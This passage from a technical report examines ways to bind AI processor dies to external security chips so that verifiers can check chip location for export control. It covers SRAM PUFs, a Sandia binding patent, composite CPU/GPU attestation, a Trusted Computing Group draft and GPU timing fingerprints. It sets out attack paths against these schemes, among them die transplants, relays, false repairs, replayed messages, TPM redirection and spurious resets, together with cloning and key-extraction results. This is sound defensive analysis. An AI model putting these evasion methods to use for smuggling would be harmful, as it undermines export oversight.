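The helper data also limits the secrecy of the reading to at most 179 bits, because anyone who had both the helper data and the 179 bits that went into the code could work out all 2,295 protected bits. Hashing down to 128 bits leaves a margin of 51 bits for bias and other imperfections.

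Synopsys's product derives a 256-bit key from as little as one kilobyte of SRAM, a negligible area on a large AI processor, which has tens of megabytes. Bijnens and van der Leest give an average failure rate below 10<sup>−12</sup>, and below 10<sup>−9</sup> even if noise rises to 25%. A million dies restarting every week for five years would restart 260 million times, and even at the higher rate, fewer than one failure would be expected.

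### Sandia's scheme for binding chips

The patent's main purpose is to let chips recognise the particular partners with which they were enrolled. In the running case, D1 and K1 would each contain a PUF for binding, and a fuzzy extractor would turn their readings into stable values *r*<sub>D</sub> and *r*<sub>K</sub>. K1 would also have a public and private key pair, which it derives from a second PUF whose output never leaves the chip. A signed list holds the public key, indexed by K1's identity. Enrolment has two steps:

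1. D1 encrypts *r*<sub>D</sub> with K1's public key and sends it to K1.
2. K1 decrypts *r*<sub>D</sub> and publishes *w* = *r*<sub>D</sub> ⊕ *r*<sub>K</sub>.

The value *w* is a second kind of helper data that links the chips. An outsider cannot recover either secret from it, but D1 can compute *r*<sub>K</sub> = *r*<sub>D</sub> ⊕ *w*, and K1 can compute *r*<sub>D</sub> in the same way. To authenticate each other later, both chips read their PUFs again and exchange challenges:

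- D1 → K1: *e*<sub>D</sub>, Hash(*r*<sub>K</sub>, *e*<sub>D</sub>), Hash(*r*<sub>K</sub>) ⊕ *s*<sub>D</sub>
- K1 → D1: *e*<sub>K</sub>, Hash(*r*<sub>D</sub>, *e*<sub>K</sub>), Hash(*r*<sub>D</sub>) ⊕ *s*<sub>K</sub>

Here *e*<sub>D</sub> and *e*<sub>K</sub> are test values, preferably random, and *s*<sub>D</sub> and *s*<sub>K</sub> are random contributions to a session key. Each chip checks the first hash it receives, recovers the other chip's contribution and computes the session key *s*<sub>D</sub> ⊕ *s*<sub>K</sub>.

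If K1 relies on the hash check alone, it would accept a recording of an old message from D1, because the sender chooses the test value. The recording does not give an attacker the new session key, so the attack should fail once K1 requires D1 to use that key. For a location check, K1 should therefore require a MAC from D1 over the verifier's random number, made with the session key, before it signs anything.

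Sandia's patent adds periodic checks. A "major" cycle repeats the full exchange. In the "minor" cycles between major ones, the chips only agree on a fresh key. A minor cycle needs no authentication of its own because its messages travel over the channel that the last major cycle authenticated. The patent warns that if the chips leave that channel unprotected, a malicious device between them can let the authentication finish and then insert its own messages or take one chip's place. Authenticating every message prevents this, but it does not keep the chips close together. The patent even suggests binding devices in different places over the internet.

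On a board with many chips, one chip can collect a PUF value from each of the others, combine them with its own and generate a key pair for the whole system. It erases the private key after each use and has to rebuild it for the next challenge. The private key should therefore exist only when every chip contributes, which would be useful for binding. In the basic version, however, each chip always sends the same secret value encrypted under the same public key, so a recording of D1's contribution would still work after D1 was removed. The patent's alternative sends these values through the binding protocol, which would prevent such a replay if each session used a fresh key.

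### When somebody replaces a chip

If D2 replaces D1, D2's PUF gives a different value, so D2 cannot compute *r*<sub>K</sub> from *w*, its hash is wrong, and K1 stops. After a real repair, a technician must repeat enrolment so that K1 and D2 publish a new linking value, *w*′ = *r*<sub>D2</sub> ⊕ *r*<sub>K</sub>.

A smuggler could repeat the enrolment too. The patent's partial remedy is to sign every linking value and have the chips check the signature. To substitute one chip, an attacker would then have to replace every device whose linking values share the same memory, enrol them all again and re-sign the values. Even then, anyone who checked the chips against the list of public keys would notice the change. In the running case, whoever holds the signing key could still approve a false repair.

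Reusing *r*<sub>K</sub> also lets D1 impersonate the die that replaced it. D1 has *r*<sub>K</sub> from the first enrolment, so after the repair it can compute *r*<sub>D2</sub> = *w*′ ⊕ *r*<sub>K</sub>. The patent describes the same leak in a chain of three devices and mentions using a separate PUF value for each link. K1 would need a new PUF value after every repair. The patent also describes programmable elements beside the PUF that could supply one by permanently changing its output.

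### Heat and age

Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 28 microcontroller boards, 14 each of two closely related models. They built a reference pattern for every board from 50 readings at 25 °C, then compared it with 50 new readings at each of three temperatures. These are the average shares of bits that differed:

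| Model | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.3% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.8% | 4.2% | 7.7% |

The worst reading differed by 11.4%. According to Zeinzinger and colleagues, the reading error depends on the difference from the temperature at enrolment. A GPU enrolled on a cool factory test bench might later restart while very hot, so 50 °C is a mild test. The microcontrollers also came from a 90-nanometre process, far older than those used for current AI chips. Bijnens and van der Leest report average noise below about 15% between −55 and 150 °C, over millions of measurements, but they sell the technology and do not break the figure down by chip.

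A die can reduce noise by using only its most stable cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) reports error rates of 1% at normal temperature, 1.33% at high temperature and 1.67% after five hours of continuous operation. A five-hour test provides little evidence about error rates in a processor that may run for five years.

Long use matters because holding the same value stresses some of a cell's transistors more than others, which slowly shifts their threshold voltages. Maes, Beringuier-Boher and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and analysis of aging impact on SRAM PUFs*, model this effect for the FinFET transistors of advanced chips. Synopsys says its patented countermeasure guarantees reliability over a product's lifetime. Zeinzinger and colleagues explain that overwriting the start-up pattern after use helps against ageing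 and stops other software from reading the pattern. Stephen Vellankanni (2026), in *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays*, found that start-up values can also retain traces of data that the memory held under prolonged stress.

### Copying an "unclonable" function

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) used a focused ion beam to edit a chip's circuit, producing a physical clone of an SRAM PUF that gave the same response as the original. This shows that an SRAM PUF can be cloned, but because the target was their own proof-of-concept circuit, the result is a weaker guide to the cost of copying one in a modern processor.

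Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann showed in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* that an attacker can sometimes clone an SRAM PUF without opening the chip. Their method relies on SRAM losing its contents gradually after a power cut, and they validated it on two 65-nanometre chips, each with four 8-kilobyte SRAM PUFs. The attacker must control the chip's power supply, and the device must overwrite the PUF memory with a known value. Overwriting is otherwise good practice, so a designer should presumably use unpredictable values.

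*Feasibly clonable functions* (2013) argues from such work that standard failure-analysis equipment can recover the full response of the most common type of PUF, and that an SRAM PUF is only marginally more secure than ordinary key storage. Bijnens and van der Leest reply that security laboratories and customers attacked Synopsys's PUF with electron microscopes, lasers, ion beams and probes without finding a weakness. They do not name the laboratories or publish the tests. The published attacks, however, used older chips. Neither side's evidence shows how much it would cost to extract the key from a current AI processor. A smuggler also needs D1 to keep working afterwards, which rules out methods that destroy the die.

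### What a PUF adds to a fused key

The main benefit is that the die contains no key when the power is off, so someone who examines an unpowered die in a laboratory cannot find the key in its fuses. The helper data can be stored in ordinary flash memory, although losing or corrupting it makes the key unrecoverable.

A PUF also simplifies production. The factory does not have to generate a secret, deliver it to the die or protect a list of secrets, which would otherwise be a large part of the cost of mutual authentication. It still has to enrol the die and either record a public key or pair the die with K1. A die that generates its own random key and programs it into its fuses offers much the same benefit.

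Once the die is running, the difference mostly disappears. Bijnens and van der Leest say the key is present only for a very short time, but that depends on how often the die needs it. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) notes that start-up values are not available at runtime. To answer location checks between restarts, D1 must therefore keep its key in a circuit, unless it has a separate block of SRAM that it can switch off and on.

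An attacker can look for the key in the state of a powered chip. *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated a physical attack that reads secrets this way. Such an attack does not depend on whether the key originally came from fuses or a PUF. According to CASA's *Researchers uncover new security vulnerability in FPGA chips*, the team succeeded against versions of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, running on FPGAs, and bypassed the alarm that should have responded. They told the manufacturers AMD and Microchip and tested a remedy.

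A PUF therefore changes the running case very little compared with a fused secret. A copied secret still works, because D2 needs only the bits of D1's key and does not have to reproduce D1's transistors.

### Do AI processors have PUFs?

Bijnens and van der Leest list high-performance FPGAs and data-centre chips among the products that use SRAM PUFs. Some companies run AI models on FPGAs, so some AI work probably already runs on hardware with a PUF. But Bijnens and van der Leest name no AI accelerator, and there seems to be no public documentation of a PUF in any of the large GPUs that export controls mainly target. The documented identity key in NVIDIA's H100 is stored in fuses.

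PUFs can be built in advanced manufacturing processes. *A Physical Unclonable Function Leveraging Hot Carrier Injection Aging* (2023) describes a test array in the Intel 4 process. The design deliberately stresses transistors to strengthen their existing biases, which brings the error rate close to zero. A maker that already has a fused key may still see little reason to add a PUF.

Adding a PUF to dies already in customers' hands is harder, but it may not require a new circuit, because Synopsys offers an SRAM PUF as software that a firmware update can install. This code must run before anything overwrites the memory, and if a GPU accepts only signed firmware, only the manufacturer could add it. Zeinzinger and colleagues warn that many microcontrollers keep their SRAM powered during a reset, so a restart may not return the memory to its power-up state.

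Enrolment would then happen in a building the owner controls. If D1 had already left site A, the smuggler could enrol D2 under D1's name, and D2's new key would be genuine. The manufacturer would need earlier evidence of which die it was enrolling, such as a key already in the die or an inspector at the rack.

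## Attestation that covers both parts

If K1 and D1 each sign the verifier's random number *N*, the verifier knows that both chips were running, but neither signature identifies the other chip. The two could be on one board or in different countries, and they may never have exchanged a message.

The evidence is stronger if each chip's signed statement names its partner:

Sign(K1's private key; *N*, D1's public key)

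Sign(D1's private key; *N*, K1's public key)

Such evidence is cross-endorsed, and it is meaningful only if each chip has authenticated the other before signing. If K1 just copies a public key from the server's software, a smuggler who controls that software can supply any key.

### Combined CPU and GPU attestation

Some cloud servers already produce signed reports from two processors at once. A customer can rent a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the cloud company cannot read it. If the virtual machine also uses a GPU, the customer wants evidence about both processors before sending any secrets. Here the CPU corresponds to K1 and the GPU to D1.

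Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks such evidence for customers, offers "composite" attestation for confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs. Intel (2026) describes the process:

1. Client software collects a signed report from the CPU and, through NVIDIA's driver, one from each of up to eight GPUs.
2. Intel's service verifies the CPU's report and forwards the GPUs' reports to NVIDIA's own attestation service.
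3. NVIDIA's service compares the GPUs' measurements with reference values and returns a signed result.
4. Intel's service checks NVIDIA's signature and places the result inside its own signed token, next to the result for the CPU.

Intel's signature covers both results, so nobody can replace one of them afterwards. But the signature shows only that the two kinds of report arrived in the same request. The documentation even allows the GPU to be in a remote server, as long as the GPU's driver runs there too.

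The sample token contains an identifier for the CPU's platform and one for each GPU, but no field that shows whether they share a machine. Intel's sample policies, which are rules a customer can apply to a token, check properties such as signatures, firmware, GPU models and driver versions. None of them compares the CPU with the GPUs. A verifier could check the identifiers against its own list of pairs, but the link would then come from that list rather than from the composite token.

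Software establishes the secure connection between the CPU and the GPU. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with the GPU and derives from it all the keys that protect traffic between them. If the CPU's report includes measurements that cover the driver, a customer can reason that a trustworthy driver will send secrets only to a GPU it has checked. The GPU's report cannot replace those measurements because, as CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) points out, it covers the GPU's firmware but not the integrity of the driver that loads that firmware.

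CENSUS, a security company, tested the combination on Google Cloud in April 2025. Intel's composite method did not yet work there, so CENSUS linked the CPU and GPU reports itself. A server program inside the virtual machine created a certificate, and the CPU's report included a hash of that certificate together with the client's random number. The client then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection that used the same certificate. This showed that the GPU's result came through the program that had obtained the CPU's report. But the program also chose the random number for the GPU, so the client had to trust it to ensure that the GPU's report was fresh, too.

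This kind of link may be enough for secrecy, because data encrypted for a genuine GPU stays secret wherever the GPU is. A location check needs more, because an uncompromised driver can have a valid session with a GPU in another country. The weakness also affects ordinary confidential computing. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that NVIDIA's GPU attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine, and that researchers used a valid report from one GPU to impersonate another.

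### Attempts to link the reports

*Proof of Cloud* ties a confidential virtual machine to a TPM by putting a hash of a TPM key in the CPU's signed report. The key belongs to a virtual TPM, which the host provides in software, and works only while the host's software matches approved measurements. The server's physical TPM signs a statement that vouches for the key.

The paper warns against treating matching measurements as proof of a single machine, because two servers with identical software produce identical values. The physical TPM's certificate therefore has to identify the machine. The design also assumes that the cloud company prevents physical tampering, partly because an attack on its own servers would ruin its reputation, but an importer who plans to sell the GPUs has no such reputation to protect.

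Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for combined attestation results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines an optional field that records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with a value of true, false or unknown. The proposal does not specify what proof a verifier needs before setting the field to true. A second field gives the purpose of a GPU's report, so that nobody can pass off a report made for managing the data centre as one made for a virtual machine.

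Kostal and colleagues also assume that the hardware stays the same after deployment. The result describes the machine as it was when the evidence was collected, and the operator must block later changes such as adding a GPU. In an export case, the operator may be the one making the change.

*An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), by Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers, proposes that a lead component, such as a server's root of trust, collect evidence from the other components. The lead component signs hashes of that evidence together with its own measurements. This fixes the contents of the bundle, but the other components don't endorse the lead component in return. If the lead component is K1, it could gather D2's evidence after a transplant and sign a statement that is accurate but describes the wrong die.

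### The Trusted Computing Group's draft

The Trusted Computing Group's guidance for data centres goes further by having the processor and the TPM each identify the other in signed evidence. The guidance is a release candidate dated 28 May 2026, and the group tells readers not to design products from it yet.

The guidance is about interposers, devices that an attacker inserts into the connection between two chips to read or change the traffic. It assumes an attacker who can drop, alter or redirect any command on its way to the TPM, replace the processor's start-up firmware, or steal the TPM and send it commands elsewhere, which amounts to a transplant. The attacker may not need physical access, because some servers already have a programmable chip between the processor and the TPM, and an attacker might take it over remotely.

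The processor needs a root of trust on its own die, which the group calls an integrated root of trust. This circuit has to measure all the firmware that runs before the processor can communicate with the TPM. These measurements never cross the connection to the TPM, so an attacker on that connection cannot change them.

The root of trust must also include a DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a component that holds DICE keys and uses them on behalf of firmware. DICE was originally meant for small devices, in which each layer of software receives a private key from the layer before it. A server processor has many start-up stages, and any of them could leak such a key. With a DPE, firmware submits data and gets back a signature without having access to the private key.

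In the running case, D1 would contain the integrated root of trust and its DPE, and K1 would be the TPM.

### The start-up sequence

The main version of the design uses SPDM and works as follows:

1. D1's root of trust derives a signing key from the die secret and a measurement of its own firmware. A certificate chain connects this key to D1's manufacturer.
2. The root of trust measures the server's start-up firmware and passes the result to the DPE.
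3. The start-up firmware reads K1's public key and sends a hash of it to the DPE. The DPE derives a new signing key for D1 and records the hash in that key's certificate.
4. The firmware opens an SPDM session with K1, and the DPE signs with D1's new key. Commands now reach K1 encrypted, and either chip can detect a change to them.
5. The firmware creates a "reset checkpoint" in K1, whose purpose is explained below. It then closes the session, has the DPE change D1's key once more, and opens another session with the resulting key.
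6. The firmware creates whatever protected objects it needs in K1, such as signing keys. It attaches a rule to each one, so that K1 will use the object only in a session opened with D1's current key.
7. The firmware starts the next stage of software. It can pass on the secrets of the open session or let that stage open its own.

Leaving out some detail, D1's two main keys are

early key = *F*(die secret, firmware measurements, hash of K1's public key)

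late key = *F*(early key, constant)

The constant can have any value. It only has to make the late key different from the early one, so that later software cannot use the early key.

The same die, firmware and TPM produce the same keys at every start, so objects that K1 created earlier still work. If any of the three changes, the late key changes too, and K1 will not use the old objects. If D1's software finds while running that a command did not reach K1 as sent, it closes the session, deletes the session's secrets and has the DPE disable D1's key until the next restart.

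### What the verifier combines

Suppose that one of the objects from step 6 is a signing key, *Q*, which K1 uses to answer location checks. The verifier needs four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Output of TPM2_Certify, a command that makes a TPM sign a description of one of its objects | K1 contains *Q* and will use it only in a session opened with a particular processor key |
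| D1's certificate chain | That key belongs to D1, which is running particular firmware and recorded K1 as its TPM |
| K1's endorsement certificate and the machine's platform certificate | K1 is a genuine TPM, and the issuer listed K1 and D1 in the same machine |
| *Q*'s signature on *N* | The server can use *Q* now |

K1's TPM2_Certify output identifies D1's key, and D1's certificate identifies K1, so the output and D1's certificate chain endorse each other. The platform certificate is the pairing record.

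The signature on *N* is needed because everything else could be old. If the object is a decryption key, the verifier can instead encrypt a credential so that only that key can decrypt it, and treat later use of the credential as proof.

K1 also has several keys. The platform certificate points to the endorsement key, D1's certificate records the key that K1 uses for sessions, and TPM2_Certify may use a third. The verifier must confirm that all of them belong to the same TPM, because otherwise a second TPM could supply part of the evidence.

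The draft's first choice is for the processor to record every firmware measurement in the DPE. Sending a measurement to the TPM is also acceptable if the verifier can prove that it travelled through the secure session. The firmware can provide this proof by writing to a storage location that only D1's key can extend, or by having the TPM keep a signed audit of the commands it received. The group advises verifiers not to judge the processor's firmware by the TPM's ordinary registers, because anyone on the connection can add to them.

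### Redirection and false resets

An encrypted session doesn't help if the firmware has opened it with the wrong TPM. In the attack the group calls redirection, D1's measurements go to a second TPM, which may be implemented only in software, while the genuine TPM receives false measurements. The genuine TPM then reports that the server is running approved software when it isn't. D1 doesn't detect the attack because its own session works normally.

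Step 3 of the start-up sequence prevents this. D1's certificate names the TPM that received the measurements, so the verifier can see that it was the wrong one. D1's key also changes, which makes existing objects in the genuine TPM unusable.

Second-stage redirection begins after D1 has recorded the genuine TPM's key. The certificate is then correct, but measurements of later software, such as the operating system's kernel, go to another TPM. To guard against this, the start-up firmware keeps K1's public key in memory and passes it to the next stage. Each stage compares it with the key of the TPM that responds. If they differ, the stage has the DPE disable D1's key until the next restart. The comparison relies on uncompromised software at each stage, which is another reason to record all firmware in the integrated root of trust.

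A TPM clears its registers when the server restarts, and a spurious reset exploits this. An attacker who resets only the TPM erases the true measurements and can replace them with false ones while D1 keeps running. Because no command is missing, nothing triggers D1 to disable its key.

The reset checkpoint from step 5 lets the verifier detect a TPM reset. It is a storage location that the TPM also clears on a reset, and only the early key can create it. D1 gives up the early key immediately afterwards, so nothing can recreate the checkpoint until D1 restarts. If the checkpoint is missing, the verifier can conclude that the TPM has been reset since D1 started. Measurements in the integrated root of trust survive a TPM reset.

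### A fallback without SPDM

Many existing systems cannot run SPDM between the processor and the TPM. For these, the draft offers a stopgap that uses ordinary TPM sessions. The firmware generates a random value, called a salt, and encrypts it with K1's public key. Both sides derive the session keys from the salt. Only the TPM that holds K1's private key can decrypt the salt, so a working session confirms that the firmware is communicating with that TPM.

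Encrypting with K1's public key does not authenticate the sender, since anyone can do it. The firmware therefore loads D1's public key into K1 and sets a rule that K1 may use the protected objects only after D1 has signed an authorisation with its private key. K1's reply includes a message authentication code made with the session's keys. A correct code confirms that K1 carried out the original command and that nobody substituted a different public key. D1's certificate still names K1, and the firmware still creates a reset checkpoint.

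The fallback may suit a location check slightly better than the SPDM version, in which one signature can open a session that lasts for months. The TPM standard allows D1's signature to cover a random number that K1 has just chosen. If D1's firmware always includes that number, each use of *Q* would need a new signature from D1.

### No pairing step

This design has no pairing procedure for K1 and D1. K1 has no list of permitted dies and will create an object for any processor that requests one. Under the draft, the verifier decides whether a particular TPM and processor should be together.

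This avoids the secure key handling that makes shared-key designs expensive, and K1 has no re-pairing command that an attacker could abuse. After a repair, K1 works with the new die immediately, and only the record has to change.

In return, the verifier alone must keep D2 out. If a smuggler replaces D1 with D2 and restarts the server, K1 will create a new signing key tied to D2. K1's statement will name D2's key, D2's certificate will name K1, and every signature will be valid, because the two chips really are connected. Only the platform certificate, or a registry with the same information, shows that the verifier should expect D1.

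That division of labour seems reasonable for export control, since a regulator would probably want to make the decision itself. It is less useful to a customer who has no reliable record of what the factory assembled.

### Exclusions and firmware updates

The draft excludes these attacks, among others:

- stealing D1's die secret, or the seeds from which K1 derives its keys
- opening either chip's package
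- reading secrets from the processor's memory
- exploiting unknown bugs in approved firmware
- interfering with traffic inside a chip, or between the processors of a multi-socket server
- denial of service

Most of these limits are sensible for guidance about one connection on a circuit board. They are harder to accept in an export case, because a smuggler has the hardware for as long as necessary and may have spare boards to practise on. Denial of service is a smaller concern, since blocking a response does not make the verifier accept anything false. But the verifier needs a rule for boards that stop responding, or a smuggler could disconnect them and blame a fault.

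The draft leaves the problem of firmware updates unsolved. D1's keys depend on its start-up firmware, so an update changes them, and K1 then blocks the use of every object tied to the old keys. The group lists transferring objects across updates as a non-goal. If one of these objects protects an encrypted disk, the owner must arrange another way to recover the data before installing the update.

Firmware updates should be easier to handle in a location check, because *Q* protects no stored data. The firmware can create a replacement for *Q* after each update and send the verifier new evidence. The verifier must then identify D1 by the permanent identity higher in its certificate chain, because every updated board would appear to be missing if the verifier recognised only *Q*.

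A manufacturer could instead use an existing TPM feature that lets a named authority approve new rules for an object. The authority would approve D1's new key before the update, so *Q* would survive. But it could approve D2's key in the same way, which brings back the risk of a false repair.

### The running case

Assume that the verifier checks all the evidence, including the record that K1 belongs with D1. The variants then turn out as follows:

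| Variant | Does the smuggler succeed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K1 alone | Usually not | K1 will not use *Q* without a session that D1's key opened |
| Genuine decoy | No | The evidence names D2, but the record names D1 |
| Relay | Yes, unless timing exposes it | The session detects altered messages, not distance |
| False repair | Yes | The new record names D2 |
| Copied secret | Yes | A copy of D1's secret can produce D1's keys |

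The "usually" in "usually not" is there because the start-up firmware may pass on session secrets in step 7. If other hardware obtained them, K1 would keep using *Q* after D1 was gone, until K1's next reset.

The draft mentions an alternative in which the integrated root of trust keeps the session secrets and lets software use them indirectly. The verifier could also close the gap by requiring D1's DPE to sign *N* as well.

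### What a GPU board would need

The draft covers server processors and BMCs with TPMs. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a similar scheme for a GPU and its external root of trust, so the changes suggested here are inferences from what Gu and colleagues found on the H100.

The H100 already has several of the necessary parts. It derives its attestation key by mixing a fused secret with firmware measurements, much as DICE does, and it can take part in an SPDM session. On boards with an external root of trust, that root is a Microchip controller called the CEC1736.

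The two chips would first need a session in which each authenticates the other. In the Trusted Computing Group's design, the processor opens the session. The H100 acts as the responder when NVIDIA's driver opens a session with it, so it may be easier to have the external chip open this one. NVIDIA would have to add this function to both chips' firmware, and the board would need a suitable channel between the chips.

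The GPU would also have to identify the external chip in its signed evidence. To copy the draft exactly, the GPU would include the external chip's public key when deriving its own attestation key, which might require changing start-up code permanently fixed in the silicon. A lighter version would put a hash of that public key in the GPU's attestation report. A firmware update could perhaps use one of the report's 64 measurement records to hold it.

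The external chip would also need a rule like the one that protects *Q*. TPMs have a standard system of rules for their keys, but a general-purpose controller would probably need new firmware to enforce such a rule. The controller could not apply the rule to every key, because it has to check the GPU's firmware before the GPU can authenticate itself. A separate key for location checks would solve this. The controller could still attest the flash memory at any time, even if the GPU had failed, but it would answer location checks only after authenticating the GPU.

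Finally, the board's manufacturer would have to record both public keys. A firmware update could add the new functions to boards already in use, but it could not show which chips were originally together. If NVIDIA's production records link each GPU's fused identity to a particular external chip, the company could create these records without physical access to the boards. Otherwise it could only register whichever pair responded, which might not be the original one. Enrolling a PUF after the sale has the same weakness.

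## Recognising a die by how it computes

Every binding described so far needs a secret in the compute die. A GPU already in use may have no suitable secret, or the verifier may worry that somebody has extracted it. A die fingerprint needs no stored key. It is a measurement of the die's behaviour, such as how long its circuits take to complete an operation, and ordinary software can collect it. Like a PUF, it relies on small differences between chips of the same design, but it needs no special circuit.

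### How identical GPUs differ

A large NVIDIA GPU has a hundred or more processor cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a web page can tell supposedly identical GPUs apart by timing their cores. A script on the page makes the GPU draw a set of points, one of which requires a very slow calculation, and times the whole drawing. That time depends mostly on the speed of the core that handles the slow point. The script repeats this with a different slow point each time, and a machine-learning program learns which series of times comes from which computer.

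The program picked the right computer from ten identical ones with NVIDIA GTX 1650 GPUs 95.8% of the time when the script used the GPU's own timer, and 70% with a timer outside the GPU. To check that the hardware was responsible, Laor and colleagues took two computers with graphics circuits inside the main processor, exchanged their hard disks, put them back, and then exchanged the processors. The program's answers moved with the processors. In a separate 24-day trial, accuracy was lower and declined slightly over time in the Chrome browser.

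Later methods dropped the timer. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren make GPU threads compete for a lock that only one can hold at a time, and use the order in which the threads get it as the fingerprint. On six identical GTX 1650 machines, this method was 16 times faster than the older one and up to 1.5 times as accurate. Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) introduced a similar method, AtomicIncrement, in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*.

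Some of the differences come from distance within the chip. Jin, Rocca and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Real GPU NoC Characteristics*, measured several generations of NVIDIA GPUs and found that the delay between a core and a section of memory varies by up to about 70%, depending on their positions on the die. Every die of a model has the same floor plan, but the maker may disable different cores on different dies.

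Other measurements identify only the GPU model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test based on the small rounding errors that build up in a fixed series of calculations. These errors are the same on every GPU of the same model. The test would expose an older processor left behind as a decoy, but D2 in the running case would pass.

### Who measures the die?

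A fingerprint binds K1 to D1 if K1 or the verifier rejects any die that doesn't match it. If K1 does the checking, it stores D1's fingerprint, has D1 run a test after each challenge, and signs *N* only if the result is close enough. If the verifier does the checking, somebody has to enrol D1 before sale by recording its test results. The verifier later chooses a test, D1 runs it, K1 signs the result together with *N*, and the verifier compares the result with the record.

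A secure element could not make fine timing measurements itself, so D1 would have to time itself and report the figures. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, timed each core's reads from the shared cache. On average, the slowest core took 57 clock cycles (about 23 nanoseconds) longer than the fastest. A secure element on a 400-kilobit I2C bus needs 22.5 microseconds to receive a single byte, almost a thousand times that difference.

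The bus has enough bandwidth for that. With 32 two-byte measurements for each of the L40's 142 cores, the report would be about 9 kilobytes and take 0.2 seconds to send. But K1 would then be checking a list of numbers, with no way to determine whether D1 had measured them or software on the server had fabricated them.

A BMC has more memory and usually faster connections, but it has the same problem. The server's main processor normally starts programs on a GPU, through NVIDIA's driver, so the BMC would have to rely on software that the smuggler controls to run the test. NVIDIA could put the test in the GPU's firmware and let the BMC start it directly. But the GPU would need a key to prove that the results came from that firmware, and a GPU with a key could sign *N* instead of running the test.

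A nearby checker can still learn something by timing a whole test. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) did this on NVIDIA's A100 to check whether an attacker had altered the GPU's software. Its checker runs in a protected part of the server's CPU and reaches the GPU over a connection with a delay of about 500 nanoseconds. The checker sends random numbers to the GPU, which uses them to start a checksum of the checking code itself. The code keeps the whole GPU busy, so any instruction an attacker adds should delay the answer.

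The best version took 0.494 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the time limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. When they inserted one extra instruction, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

A BMC's clock should be good enough for this kind of timing, but the checker also needs the correct checksum, which took 21.6 seconds to calculate on an AMD server processor and 102 seconds on an Intel one. A secure element would need far longer, unless somebody had calculated the answers in advance. SAGE also does not identify individual dies, since another A100 at the same clock speed should produce the same checksum in the same time. It assumes that the owner knows which GPU is installed, and it defends against remote attackers who change only software.

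The verifier is therefore better placed than K1 to make the comparison, because it can store detailed records and nobody has to change K1. But if the fingerprint does identify D1, K1's signature adds little.

### A race between processor cores

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose using no keys, because an attacker with physical access might extract them. Their test builds on AtomicIncrement. One thread on each core races to read a shared counter and add 1 to it, and the value each thread reads shows its place in the order. The cores repeat the race many times, and the complete list of values is the fingerprint.

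If the race were always the same, a smuggler could record the result once and send it again at every check. Tee and Happel therefore add a seed, a number that the verifier chooses. The seed determines which thread on each core takes part in each round and how long that thread waits before it starts. In their test of 16 seeds on 8 GPUs, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints. A seed can thus serve as the verifier's challenge if the verifier has already recorded D1's fingerprint for it and uses it in only one check.

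The main experiment used 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. Each GPU ran two seeds ten times each, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, eight runs served as the enrolled record and the other two as later checks. The distance between two fingerprints was the sum of the differences between corresponding values, and each check was matched to the GPU with the closest record.

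| Check | Correct identification | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| The better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

This is a good result for such a simple comparison with no machine learning. The intervals are about as wide as 480 and 240 independent trials would give. But 20 runs came from each GPU, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty about H200s outside the experiment.

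The experiment was also easier than a real check because it only involved finding the closest match among 24 enrolled GPUs. A verifier has to decide whether one answer is close enough to one record. That requires a distance limit, and an unenrolled decoy might fall within it. Tee and Happel report that fingerprints from the same GPU were much closer to each other than those from different GPUs, with occasional exceptions, but they give no error rates for a fixed limit.

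Happel works at TamperSec. According to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, the company develops secure physical enclosures for AI hardware. The company would benefit if buyers believed the paper's premise that attackers can extract keys from unprotected GPUs. But a fingerprint that worked without an enclosure would compete with its product.

### A map of memory delays

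*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program meant to let people who rent a GPU check which one they have been given without relying on the maker's keys. The program measures the delay between each core and a set of memory locations, testing one core at a time so that the cores do not disturb one another. It records the delays in a latency map, a table with a row for each core and a column for each location.

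To test how stable the maps were, researchers kept an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and took 358 maps, about one a minute. A core's value typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first.

Alpay and Alpay also report telling dies apart with 100% accuracy. They took the readings from each core, removed differences in average and spread, and checked whether the most similar set of readings came from the same die. However, the two dies came from an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, with 170 and 188 active cores, so the result does not show that the method can distinguish two dies of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research to claim that it can.

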